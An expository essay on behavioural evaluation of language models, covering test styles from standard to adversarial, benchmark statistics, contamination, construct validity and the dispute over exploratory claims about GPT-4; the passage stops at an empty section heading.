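# Behavioural testing of language and neural models: what standard, exploratory, hypothesis-driven, challenge and adversarial tests can show

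## Five ways to test a model by its outputs

Behavioural evaluation means judging a model by its outputs for chosen inputs, without examining its internal workings. The tester picks inputs, records the model's answers and compares them with the right ones. Most of the models in question are neural networks that process language, from small classifiers that sort sentences into categories to the large language models behind chatbots. A network contains many numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on many examples. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished network answers, so people usually find out what it does by trying it. The approach was used earlier in software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper on a testing tool called CheckList, borrows from that field the principle of "decoupling testing from implementation", which means treating the model as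 a black box so that the same tests can be run on models built very differently.

Structural evaluation examines a model's internals, either by reading its activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output) or by changing them and seeing how the answer changes. Some researchers reserve the word "evaluation" for behaviour. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, excludes work on the inner workings of models by definition. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, counts both kinds as evaluation in his course on natural language understanding, CS224u. His overview slides, *Analysis methods in NLP* (natural language processing), list adversarial testing under the behavioural heading and two techniques for studying internals under the structural one.

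### From friendly to hostile

In Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Part 1* (2023), a lecture from the same course, Potts describes five styles of behavioural test, in order of increasing hostility to the system: standard, exploratory, hypothesis-driven, challenge and adversarial. He adds a sixth, security-oriented testing, which uses inputs no ordinary user would type, such as odd strings of characters, to see whether the model produces something unsafe.

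One task can illustrate all five tests. In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must output one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means that the premise rules it out, and "neutral" means that neither holds. A hypothesis counts as following if an ordinary reader would infer it, even if it doesn't follow by strict logic. In one widely used dataset, for example, a girl who kneels in the dirt crying counts as a girl who is very sad.

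A standard test scores a model on held-out items from the same source as its training items. Hewitt (2023), in *Model Analysis and Explanation*, gives a typical item from MultiNLI, a large collection of NLI pairs. The premise is "He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent", the hypothesis is "He saw Jon was asleep", and the answer is entailment. Any pair from the same source can be included, whether or not it is difficult or tests a particular point. Potts's slides on adversarial testing, also in the series *Analysis methods in NLP*, describe the procedure. The developers create a dataset by a single process, such as scraping a website or paying people to label sentences. They divide it into training and test parts that share no items, build the system on the training part, and score it on the test part only after all development is finished. They report the score as an estimate of how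 well the system generalises.

Data of this sort are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every item comes from the same source with the same odds, and drawing one item does not affect which comes next. This gives a held-out score its statistical meaning, but it also makes the test easier, because the model is tested only on the kind of data it was trained on. Potts worries that readers take the score as the accuracy they will get in use, even though the test data come from a single process and data in the world do not.

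In an exploratory test, the tester tries inputs without a fixed hypothesis to find out what the model does. Potts suggests starting with questions such as whether a system has learned anything about numerical terms, or whether it copes with a new genre. For NLI, a tester curious about numbers might pair the premise "Four children are in the pool" with the hypothesis "At least three children are in the pool". If the model outputs entailment, as it should, the tester might change "at least" to "exactly", then try "several", and write more variations wherever an answer looks strange. The tester writes these items by hand, and they may well be unlike anything in the training data.

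Hypothesis-driven tests need more preparation, because the tester builds items for which rival accounts of the model predict different answers. *Behavioral Analysis and Input Attribution* (Huang, 2026) uses the premise "The judge was paid by the actor". A successful NLI model might work out who paid whom, or it might rely on a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on most test items but is not the intended rule. Here the shortcut is to output entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Both accounts predict entailment for "The actor paid the judge", so a correct answer does not favour either. For "The judge paid the actor", only the shortcut yields entailment. The two hypotheses are a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. Huang labels the reversed sentence a contradiction. "Neutral" is arguably stricter, since two people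 can pay each other, but the test works with either label because neither is entailment.

A challenge set consists of items that should be hard for a model given its training, usually because the training data seldom required the distinction being tested, such as that between two closely related words. Potts's slides take an example from a 2018 paper by Max Glockner, Vered Shwartz and Yoav Goldberg, who changed one word in existing NLI pairs. In the training pair, the premise describes an elderly couple sitting outside a restaurant, "enjoying wine", and entails "A couple drinking wine". Changing "wine" to "champagne" in the hypothesis makes the answer neutral, because the couple may be drinking another kind of wine. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace challenge sets to the test suites of the 1990s, which predate neural language models and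 were often written for machine translation. They argue that such sets are needed because ordinary benchmarks reflect how often each phenomenon occurs in natural text, so they suit the average case but can miss a wide range of other phenomena.

In an adversarial test, the tester builds or selects items to make a particular model, or kind of model, fail, perhaps after thoroughly studying its training data and behaviour. Potts's slides include an item from a set of NLI "stress tests" that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues published in 2018. The premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and the hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The phrase "true is true" is a tautology, so the answer is still entailment. But it adds words that the premise lacks, so a model that relies on word overlap may change its answer.

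The literature separates challenge and adversarial tests less sharply than these definitions do. In his slides, Potts describes "adversarial evaluations" as using new test items that the tester suspects or knows will be hard, and he includes the champagne item among them. He adds that a test need not be adversarial if the aim is only to assess a set of phenomena. The narrower usage of "adversarial" is worth keeping, because a failure means something different when the tester searched for it in one particular model.

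### One dataset, two styles

A test's style depends on how the tester chose the items and what the tester infers from the answers, so the champagne sentence can't be identified as a challenge item from its text alone. Splitting a dataset differently can also change the style of the test. *Evaluating NLU Models with Harder Generalization Tasks* (Geiger, 2019) describes a homework exercise from the Stanford course that applies NLI to single words instead of sentences. Students who split the word pairs arbitrarily get a standard test, but if they make sure that no word in the test part occurs in training, they leave the standard framework, even though the task is the same.

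The MoNLI dataset, which Potts describes in Stanford's *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023), shows that one set of items can serve two purposes. His group took sentences from SNLI, an earlier NLI collection, and replaced a word with a more specific one. "Pizza was served" entails "Food was served", but not the other way round. Negation reverses the direction, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". After training on SNLI, Google's language model BERT did very well on the pairs without negation but got almost none of the negated pairs right.

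The negated pairs can serve as a challenge set because negation is rare in the training data, which should make them hard. The model scores very low on them. They also test the hypothesis that the model ignores the word "not". If it does, it should give each negated pair the label that would be right without the negation, and so get every pair wrong. An accuracy near zero fits that prediction closely. A model that was guessing on these pairs would get some of them right.

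Burden and colleagues instead divide the field into six paradigms: benchmarking, "evals" (mostly tests for safety), construct-oriented work, exploratory work, studies of real-world impact, and a tradition of test, evaluation, verification and validation. Their scheme groups papers by goals, methods and research culture, so it is good for seeing who does what and why. Potts's list is more useful for deciding what a result supports, since that depends first on where the test items came from.

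### Score, capability and mechanism

People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from a test. A score claim is about the rate of correct answers on a stated population of inputs, for example that a model labels nine in ten MultiNLI pairs correctly. A capability claim extends beyond the items tested to a kind of task, for example that the model can tell whether one English sentence follows from another, including sentences not yet written. A mechanism claim is about how the model computes its answers, for example that it works out who did what to whom rather than counting shared words.

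Published work often slides from claims about scores to claims about capabilities. Burden and colleagues separate direct observations, such as a percentage on a benchmark, from statements about a construct, which is an underlying factor, such as low arithmetic capability, that would explain the observed behaviour. Hewitt cautions that, across many tasks, high accuracy on held-out items has not meant high accuracy on other reasonable examples, as though the models had learned the dataset and not the task. In such cases, the reported score is correct, but the model lacks the capability inferred from it.

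Huang draws a related distinction between performance, which is success on the test set, and competence. A model is competent, roughly, if it either predicts every instance of the task correctly or internally implements the correct algorithm. A complete table of answers would get every instance of a finite task right without implementing the intended algorithm. Capability and mechanism therefore need separate claims, each with its own evidence.

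### Even or odd

Potts gives a small example in which all three claims differ. It appears in the lecture that describes MoNLI and again in Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 1* (2023). A model takes a number written out in English words and outputs "even" or "odd". A tester who cannot see inside the model tries "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three", and the model gets all five right.

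Potts then reveals that the program is a lookup table with exactly those five entries, and that it outputs "odd" for any other input, including "twenty two". The model did get all five of these inputs right, but the claim that it can tell even numbers from odd ones was false, and so was any claim that it computes whether a number divides by two.

A second model passes the same five tests, and then "twenty two", "five", "eighty nine" and "fifty six" as well. Its program is better. It splits the input at the spaces, looks up the last word in a table, and outputs "odd" if the word is missing. This rule works for a number such as "fifty six" because the last word determines whether the number is odd or even. But "sixteen" is a single word that the table lacks, so the model outputs "odd". All nine of the tester's inputs happened to end in a word between "one" and "nine". If the table holds just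 those nine words, the model fails on the even numbers from ten to eighteen and on the round tens from twenty to ninety, which makes 13 errors in the numbers from 1 to 99. It would still get a respectable score of about 87% on a standard test drawn evenly from that range.

A third model gets "sixteen" right along with everything before it, and it may be right on every input. The tester can keep adding inputs, but there is no largest number, so an untried input could always reveal another error.

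In both cases that Potts resolves, the model had passed every test. He found the fault by reading the program, and only then knew which input would expose it. Testing could also have found these faults, if someone had happened to type "sixteen" or had run every number up to ninety-nine, but the earlier passes gave no sign of them. Reading the program was unusually easy here because each model was a few lines of code. In a neural network, there are only weights and activations to read, and structural methods take much more work and give less certain results.

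In *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Potts's course, Huang claims that behavioural testing offers no insight into behaviour beyond the distribution tested. Potts takes a milder view. He holds that no amount of testing gives a guarantee, but that hard and varied tests can bring the tester closer to one. The even-or-odd example supports Potts, though only some of its tests were informative. The four extra inputs showed that the second model was not the five-entry table, but only "twenty two" and "fifty six" could have shown this. The table answers "odd" by default, so it would also have passed on "five" and "eighty nine".

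## What a held-out test score supports

A user can expect the even-or-odd program that fails on "sixteen" to be wrong about one time in eight on numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 99. Standard tests are meant to support score claims like this, and they don't require a theory of how the model works.

### The common task method

Researchers adopted standard tests partly to win back the trust of their funders. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the man who led IBM's speech recognition research, describes how this happened in that field. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce complained in a published letter that speech recognition researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from them.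 Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group met this objection by keeping the training and test material fixed and comparing algorithms on it with an automatically calculated metric. Liberman calls this approach "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof".

In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and turned held-out testing into a competition between research groups. In this approach, which became known as the common task method, all the groups get the same training data, and a referee scores their systems on test items that none of them has seen. The organisers fix the metric in advance, so a group can't pick one that favours its system. A system that only stores its training examples gains nothing on the hidden items. According to Liberman, many researchers complained that the constant scoring made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the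 ready-made tasks let newcomers enter the field, and the scores gave funders proof of gradual progress before there was a product to show. Small improvements over decades made speech recognition and machine translation usable without any major breakthrough.

The modern form of the common task is the benchmark, a dataset paired with a scoring metric and usually open to everyone. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including that developers overfit to them, but still thinks that benchmarks worked. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supported steady improvements in image recognition for almost ten years under heavy competition. Hardt is puzzled that this happened even though machine learning researchers ignored statisticians' rule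 that test sets should be locked away. They put the test sets on the internet, where anyone could score a model against them as often as they liked.

### The sampling guarantee and its conditions

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 test items picked at random from a large population, such as all the questions that customers sent to a bank last year. The observed accuracy, p, is 0.9. If the tester repeatedly drew new sets of n items, the observed accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.0095. In about 95% of such draws, the observed accuracy would be within 1.96 standard deviations of the true accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on the whole population is therefore 90% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, or 88.1% to 91.9%.

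With 100 items the margin would be 5.9 points, and shrinking it to half a point would take about 13,800 items. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The calculation doesn't depend on the model either, so it is the same for a five-entry table as for a network with a trillion weights, and this generality is the best argument for standard tests.

The calculation depends on three conditions. The items must be a random draw from the population the claim is about, so the bank's interval does not apply to next year's questions or to another bank's. The answer key must be correct. The model must be independent of the items, meaning that they influenced neither its training nor any later choice between versions.

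When a model is chosen because it scored highest on a test, that score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose twenty developers submit models that are all exactly 90% accurate and make unrelated errors. By luck alone, the best of the twenty will score about 91.8% on average, and the best of a thousand such models about 93%. A leaderboard displays this best score at the top, even though the winner's true accuracy is still 90%.

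Comparing two models on the same test requires a separate calculation, because their scores differ only through the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose model A scores 91% on the 1,000 items and model B scores 90%. If A alone is right on 30 items and B alone on 20, the difference of 10 items has a standard deviation of about 7 and could easily be luck. If A alone is right on 11 items and B alone on 1, the standard deviation is only about 3.5, and the same one-point lead is unlikely to be luck. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

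### Rebuilding two test sets

By the late 2010s, image researchers had tuned their models on the same public test images for about ten years. To check whether this had made the scores misleading, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period. For CIFAR-10, they selected images from the same larger pool that its creators had used. Crowd workers labelled the new ImageNet images following the original instructions, and two graduate students on the research team labelled the new CIFAR-10 images, as paid students had done for the original.

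They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on the old population) + (accuracy on the old population − accuracy on the new population) + (accuracy on the new population − new score)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the inflation in the score from tuning on the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, which is how much harder the new population is. The third is ordinary sampling error, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images.

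Every model did worse on the new images. The table shows four of the models, with accuracies from Recht and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Test set and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
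| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |

Sampling error is far too small to explain these drops. Recht and colleagues also argue against tuning as the main cause. If it were, later models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have had the most inflated old scores, and their lead should have shrunk on new images. Instead, their lead grew. Each extra point on the old ImageNet images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 images went with 1.7. The ranking hardly changed, with the former ImageNet leader coming third and AlexNet staying 64th.

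The slopes look slightly better than they are, because a model near 100% has little room to fall. Judged by the relative increase in error rate, the best CIFAR-10 model did worst, as its error rate nearly tripled. But the argument from the ranking doesn't depend on the scale. If the newer models had improved only on the old images, the ranking should not have held on the new ones.

The remaining explanation is the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, so the original scores had depended on small details of how people filtered the photographs. The best ImageNet model had a 95% interval of 82.5% to 83.2% on the original test set, but its accuracy on the rebuilt set was more than ten points lower, about thirty times the margin of error. The interval was correct for photographs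 that passed the original filter, which is a much narrower population than most readers of the score had in mind.

Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that rankings kept replicating in later work. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 tend to do well on ImageNet, and models that do well on ImageNet do well elsewhere. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Rankings help a researcher choose an architecture, but they are less useful to someone deciding whether a spam filter loses too much genuine mail, because that decision depends on the actual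 figure.

### When the test may be in the training data

Earlier image models trained on a known collection of pictures, but language models train on text from much of the internet, and often nobody outside the company that built the model knows which text. If that text includes the test items or their sources, the model is no longer independent of the test, a problem called contamination. It can happen unintentionally, for example when a web crawl picks up a page that discusses the test questions, or when one model trains on the outputs of another that was trained on those questions.

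In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) works out what a tester can still learn when the developer may have had the whole test set. The developer's model may then be another lookup table, like the five-entry one, and the tester could not tell this from its outputs on the test.

If a small number of inputs make up most of what a model will meet in use, a test set can contain nearly all of them, and a model that has memorised the test will still do well in use. Talwar calls such a distribution amenable. His definition takes the list of at most t inputs that covers as much of the distribution as possible, and considers how the probability of an input outside the list shrinks as t grows. He proves that, without fresh items or further queries to the model, accurate evaluation is possible only when the distribution is close to one with a small number of possible inputs.

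A list of manageable length can cover most occurrences of single words. In a sample of 4.2 billion word occurrences from Reddit, with 3.46 million distinct words, the most common 1,000 words account for almost three quarters of all occurrences and the most common 10,000 for nearly 93%. Talwar infers that a moderate number of words would be enough to evaluate a system that reads English words aloud. He also describes a transit agency's chatbot, whose users will often ask how much a monthly pass costs. A tester who removed that question because it appears all over the web would be testing the wrong thing. By contrast, almost every sentence pair for natural language inference is unique, so no list of manageable length covers much of what a model could be given, and a contaminated score on such pairs supports no claim about new ones.

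Fresh inputs can help detect memorisation even when they have no labels. Talwar borrows the idea of a self-corrector from research on testing programs. Suppose a program should compute a function f that satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. The tester can choose r at random, query the program at x + r and at r, and check whether the difference matches its answer at x. A program that had only memorised the answer at x would usually fail. Most language tasks have no such identity, but Talwar considers shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions a loosely similar check. A model that can answer a question should pick the right option in any position, and he cites work in which shuffling significantly lowered the scores of several models that handle images and text.

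Contamination doesn't always destroy rankings. Talwar notes that scores on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, still correlate with scores on GSM1K, a newer set of the same kind, although GSM8K scores are poor estimates of accuracy on new problems. But rankings of language models are less stable than those of the ImageNet era. Hardt explains that this can happen even without leaked answers, because one model may have trained on more material that resembles the test. He compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed harder for the exam. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing, so that all are equally prepared.

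*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of this remedy that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no separate training data. After the models practised, their rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, a related set of mathematics questions, agreed substantially better. Two benchmarks that already ranked the models alike still did so after practice. These results support Hardt's diagnosis. However, a score after practice doesn't measure the accuracy that a customer gets from the model as sold. The unpractised score is the better guide to that, provided that the test items are fresh.

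### Answer keys, prompts and scoring rules

A fresh test can still give the wrong score if its answer key contains mistakes. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that is right on 90% of the items scores about 86%. A model can exceed 95% only by reproducing some of the mistakes, either because it shares the labellers' misconceptions or because it has seen the key. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and lists label errors among 22 recurring complaints about evaluation. It separates these errors from items on which competent people disagree. Correcting the key doesn't help with those items, because they have no single right answer.

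The prompt and the software that reads the answers also affect the score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the resulting rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large-scale evaluation whose prompts, unlike theirs, included worked examples. On ten benchmarks the two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four others the average was only 0.25. All four required models to write free answers that matched the key exactly, and Desai and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in answer format. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model that can do the mathematics may lose marks by writing "The answer is 12" where the software expects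 "12".

The scoring rule can affect how gradual a model's progress looks. Suppose that a model must produce a ten-digit number, that it gets each digit right with the same probability, and that its errors on different digits are independent. If its accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 95%, the chance that all ten are right rises from 11% to 60%. The improvement looks steady to a researcher who scores digits but sudden to one who scores whole answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, notes that researchers have reached conflicting accounts of whether abilities emerge abruptly in larger models because of the metrics they chose. Each score is correct under its own rule, so researchers have to report the rule with the score, along with the prompt and the software.

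### Construct validity

Most people who read a benchmark score want to know something broader, such as whether the model can reason or whether it is biased. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the ability or trait the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly.

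Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems with short answers, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Even if the scoring is perfect, the task may not measure the reasoning, for instance because the questions allow a shortcut. Their example is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

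Their 29 reviewers found that 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 17% used random sampling for any of their items. If the designers collected whatever questions were at hand, the interval calculated earlier, plus or minus 1.9 points, has no stated population to apply to. These percentages are approximate, because agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

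Desai and colleagues looked for construct validity in the scores instead of the papers. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and a benchmark for something else should rank them differently. They compared 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight whose scores were too bunched or too sensitive to format. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks, such as those for bias or for refusing harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all with others with the same label. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models alike, and this shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

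The method did clearly separate one pair of concepts, refusal and over-refusal, so it can detect a difference where there is one. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks, which reward turning down harmful requests, tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise turning down harmless ones, as one would expect if some models are more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

Correlated scores on "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks do not show that the benchmarks measure a single thing. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and arithmetic are different abilities, but scores on both rise with age. Model size may have a similar effect on benchmark scores. Kearns analysed a large collection of benchmark results and found that the usual statistical methods for extracting abilities from scores tend to recover model size instead. When he let size influence abilities, and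 abilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared and he could better predict results on tests left out of the analysis. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability from their comparisons. They also warn that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because the concepts they measure have several independent parts, not because the tests are bad.

How much agreement to expect is a theoretical question. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of validity. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, the ability must exist inside the model and cause the score. Showing this would take evidence about the model's internals, which researchers have so far found only for narrow behaviours. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence justifies how people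 use a score. Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They define an ability by its place in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations to other abilities and to observable tasks. The designers of a reasoning benchmark would first have to predict how strongly reasoning should correlate with memory or knowledge, and then test that prediction. The leading theory of human abilities predicts that these correlate, so the overlap that Desai and colleagues found isn't a defect by itself. Freiesleben concedes that the network for language models may differ from the human one.

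BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, may partly measure reasoning. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. On average, the correlation with reasoning benchmarks was higher by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Some of that gap may arise because the other bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another. Companies that release commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, but a better score may mean only that the new model reasons better.

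## What open-ended exploration supports

BBQ tests language models for social bias, which somebody had to suspect before the test could be written. Every benchmark starts this way, so even a very large collection covers only the abilities and faults that people have already thought of, and finding others takes exploratory testing.

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers noticed that GPT-2 would summarise an article if they put "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") after it, and would translate a French sentence if they followed it with the words "English sentence:". These were early cases of prompting, now the ordinary way to use a language model. Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarking could hardly have revealed this behaviour, because researchers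 could have fine-tuned GPT-2 for any number of tasks and scored the results without learning that it would do some of them when given the right text. Researchers found the behaviour by reading outputs and only afterwards measured it on benchmarks.

Such surprises are common because, as in other complex systems, a network's overall behaviour is hard to predict from its parts. Physicists understand a single water molecule well, but they cannot easily predict waves from that knowledge. Similarly, anyone with a network's weights can calculate what each unit does, but they cannot easily predict patterns in the text it produces. Exploration also finds behaviour for structural research to explain. After researchers observed that some models copy words from earlier in their input, others could look for the internal components that do the copying.

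Holtzman and colleagues set a standard for when an observation becomes a description of the model. They define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input, for example whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. A good rule B is short and leaves little uncertainty about the output of the model M, so the researcher looks for the rule that minimises

length of B + α × H(M | B)

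where H(M | B) is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about the output once B's prediction is known, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts against a longer rule. A striking output on one prompt falls well short of this standard, because nobody has yet said which other prompts would produce it.

### What a single output establishes

In 2022 Daras and Dimakis reported that certain nonsense words led DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to draw consistent kinds of pictures, and proposed that the system had a hidden vocabulary. Typing one of these words and getting such a picture shows that the output occurred on that input, and gives a hypothesis worth testing. The hypothesis is much harder to settle because, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, a word's failure to produce the predicted pictures may refute only the proposed meaning of that word, not the existence of a vocabulary. To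 make the claim testable, its supporters would have to specify in advance the words, their meanings and how often the right pictures should appear.

A single output also gives almost no information about how often a behaviour occurs. If a tester makes one attempt and it succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. That interval assumes the tester made only one attempt. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, so a tester who shows only the best answer can make it look reliable. Chang and Bergen (2024) survey more than 250 studies in *Language Model Behavior* and report that models of a given size and design score fairly consistently on broad benchmarks but respond unpredictably to particular inputs. They also report that small changes in the phrasing of a prompt can produce false or offensive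 text.

For some purposes, one output is enough. If a company says its assistant never gives out customers' addresses, a single transcript of it doing so disproves the claim, however rare the fault is.

### The dispute over GPT-4

The best-known exploratory study of a language model is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which Microsoft researchers released in March 2023 after trying OpenAI's GPT-4 on a wide variety of tasks. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), they concluded that GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. They called the model a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do.

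One task was to stack several objects, including a bottle and a nail. According to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, GPT-4 recommended placing the nail last, on the bottle cap, with its flat end down and its point up. This arrangement is sensible, but GPT-4 wrongly added that the sharp tip would prevent the nail from rolling or sliding off. The tip points upwards and touches nothing, so the flat head keeps the nail in place. Readers may disagree about whether the answer shows that GPT-4 can reason about physical objects, depending on whether they focus on the arrangement or the explanation. More stacking problems, with different objects, would be better evidence than further study of this answer.

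Sébastien Bubeck, who led the study, said in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning* that GPT-4 could do many, if not most, of the things he had thought it couldn't. Readers have to rely on his memory of what he expected. If he had written those expectations down beforehand, with a rule for scoring the answers, readers could have checked how many of his expectations were wrong.

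Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University objected that companies were using the research paper format for publicity. In The San Juan Daily Star, he pointed out that the researchers called their own approach subjective and informal in the introduction. They told the same reporter that they chose the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, accepted that systems like GPT-4 were powerful but doubted that their text came from anything like human reasoning. No collection of impressive answers could establish that it did, because that is a claim about the mechanism that produces them.

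Informal testing is a good way to find out what a new model might be able to do. The answers support the claim that GPT-4 produced them, and they gave other researchers good reason to test it further. The paper's title makes a far broader claim about what the model can do. To judge that claim, readers would need to know how many tasks the researchers tried, how they chose which to publish, and whether the tasks were new to the model.

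Outsiders could not check that last point without the training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to secrecy more generally in Communications of the ACM, refusing to give companies scientific credit for advances "that we know nothing about". The original observations can also be hard to repeat because, as Holtzman and colleagues note, companies often change or withdraw commercial models.

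### Forty supposed abilities

The main objection to exploration is that the tester chooses what to report. Suppose someone checks a new model for 40 abilities, none of which it has. Each check is a short set of questions with a pass mark that a guessing model reaches 5% of the time. On average, the model will pass 40 × 0.05 = 2 checks by chance. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one such pass is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A report that describes only the two passes may describe them accurately, but it will wrongly conclude that the model has both abilities.

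One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each check. With a false-positive rate of 0.125% per check (5% divided by 40), the chance of any false discovery across 40 checks falls to about 5%. But the tester needs to know how many checks were run to make this correction, and someone who has been typing prompts into a chatbot and discarding uninteresting results seldom knows the number.

The statistician John Tukey, who championed exploratory data analysis, recommended using exploration to find hypotheses and separate, carefully planned studies to confirm them. *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018), a blog post in defence of exploration, quotes his view that it would be "madness" to replace either with the other. In the example, the tester would write fresh questions for the two apparent abilities, fix the scoring in advance, and test again. A false discovery now has to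 pass both tests by chance, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The expected number of false discoveries among the original 40 checks falls from 2 to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls to about 10%. The tester no longer needs to remember the other 38 checks, because only the fresh results count as evidence.

The second round will also miss some real abilities. If each check detects a real ability 80% of the time, only 64% of real abilities will pass both. Still, this remedy is quick for language models, because a tester can often write a hundred new questions in a day and put them to the same model, whereas a medical researcher may need years to recruit new patients.

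Not all statisticians accept the division. *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that people associate exploration with graphs and confirmation with p-values, but that both are ways of checking a model against data. This is a fair point about techniques, but the 87% figure doesn't depend on technique. It arises because the tester chose which abilities to report after seeing the results, and it would be the same if the tester had judged each ability from a graph with the same error rate.

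### Exploratory research presented as confirmatory

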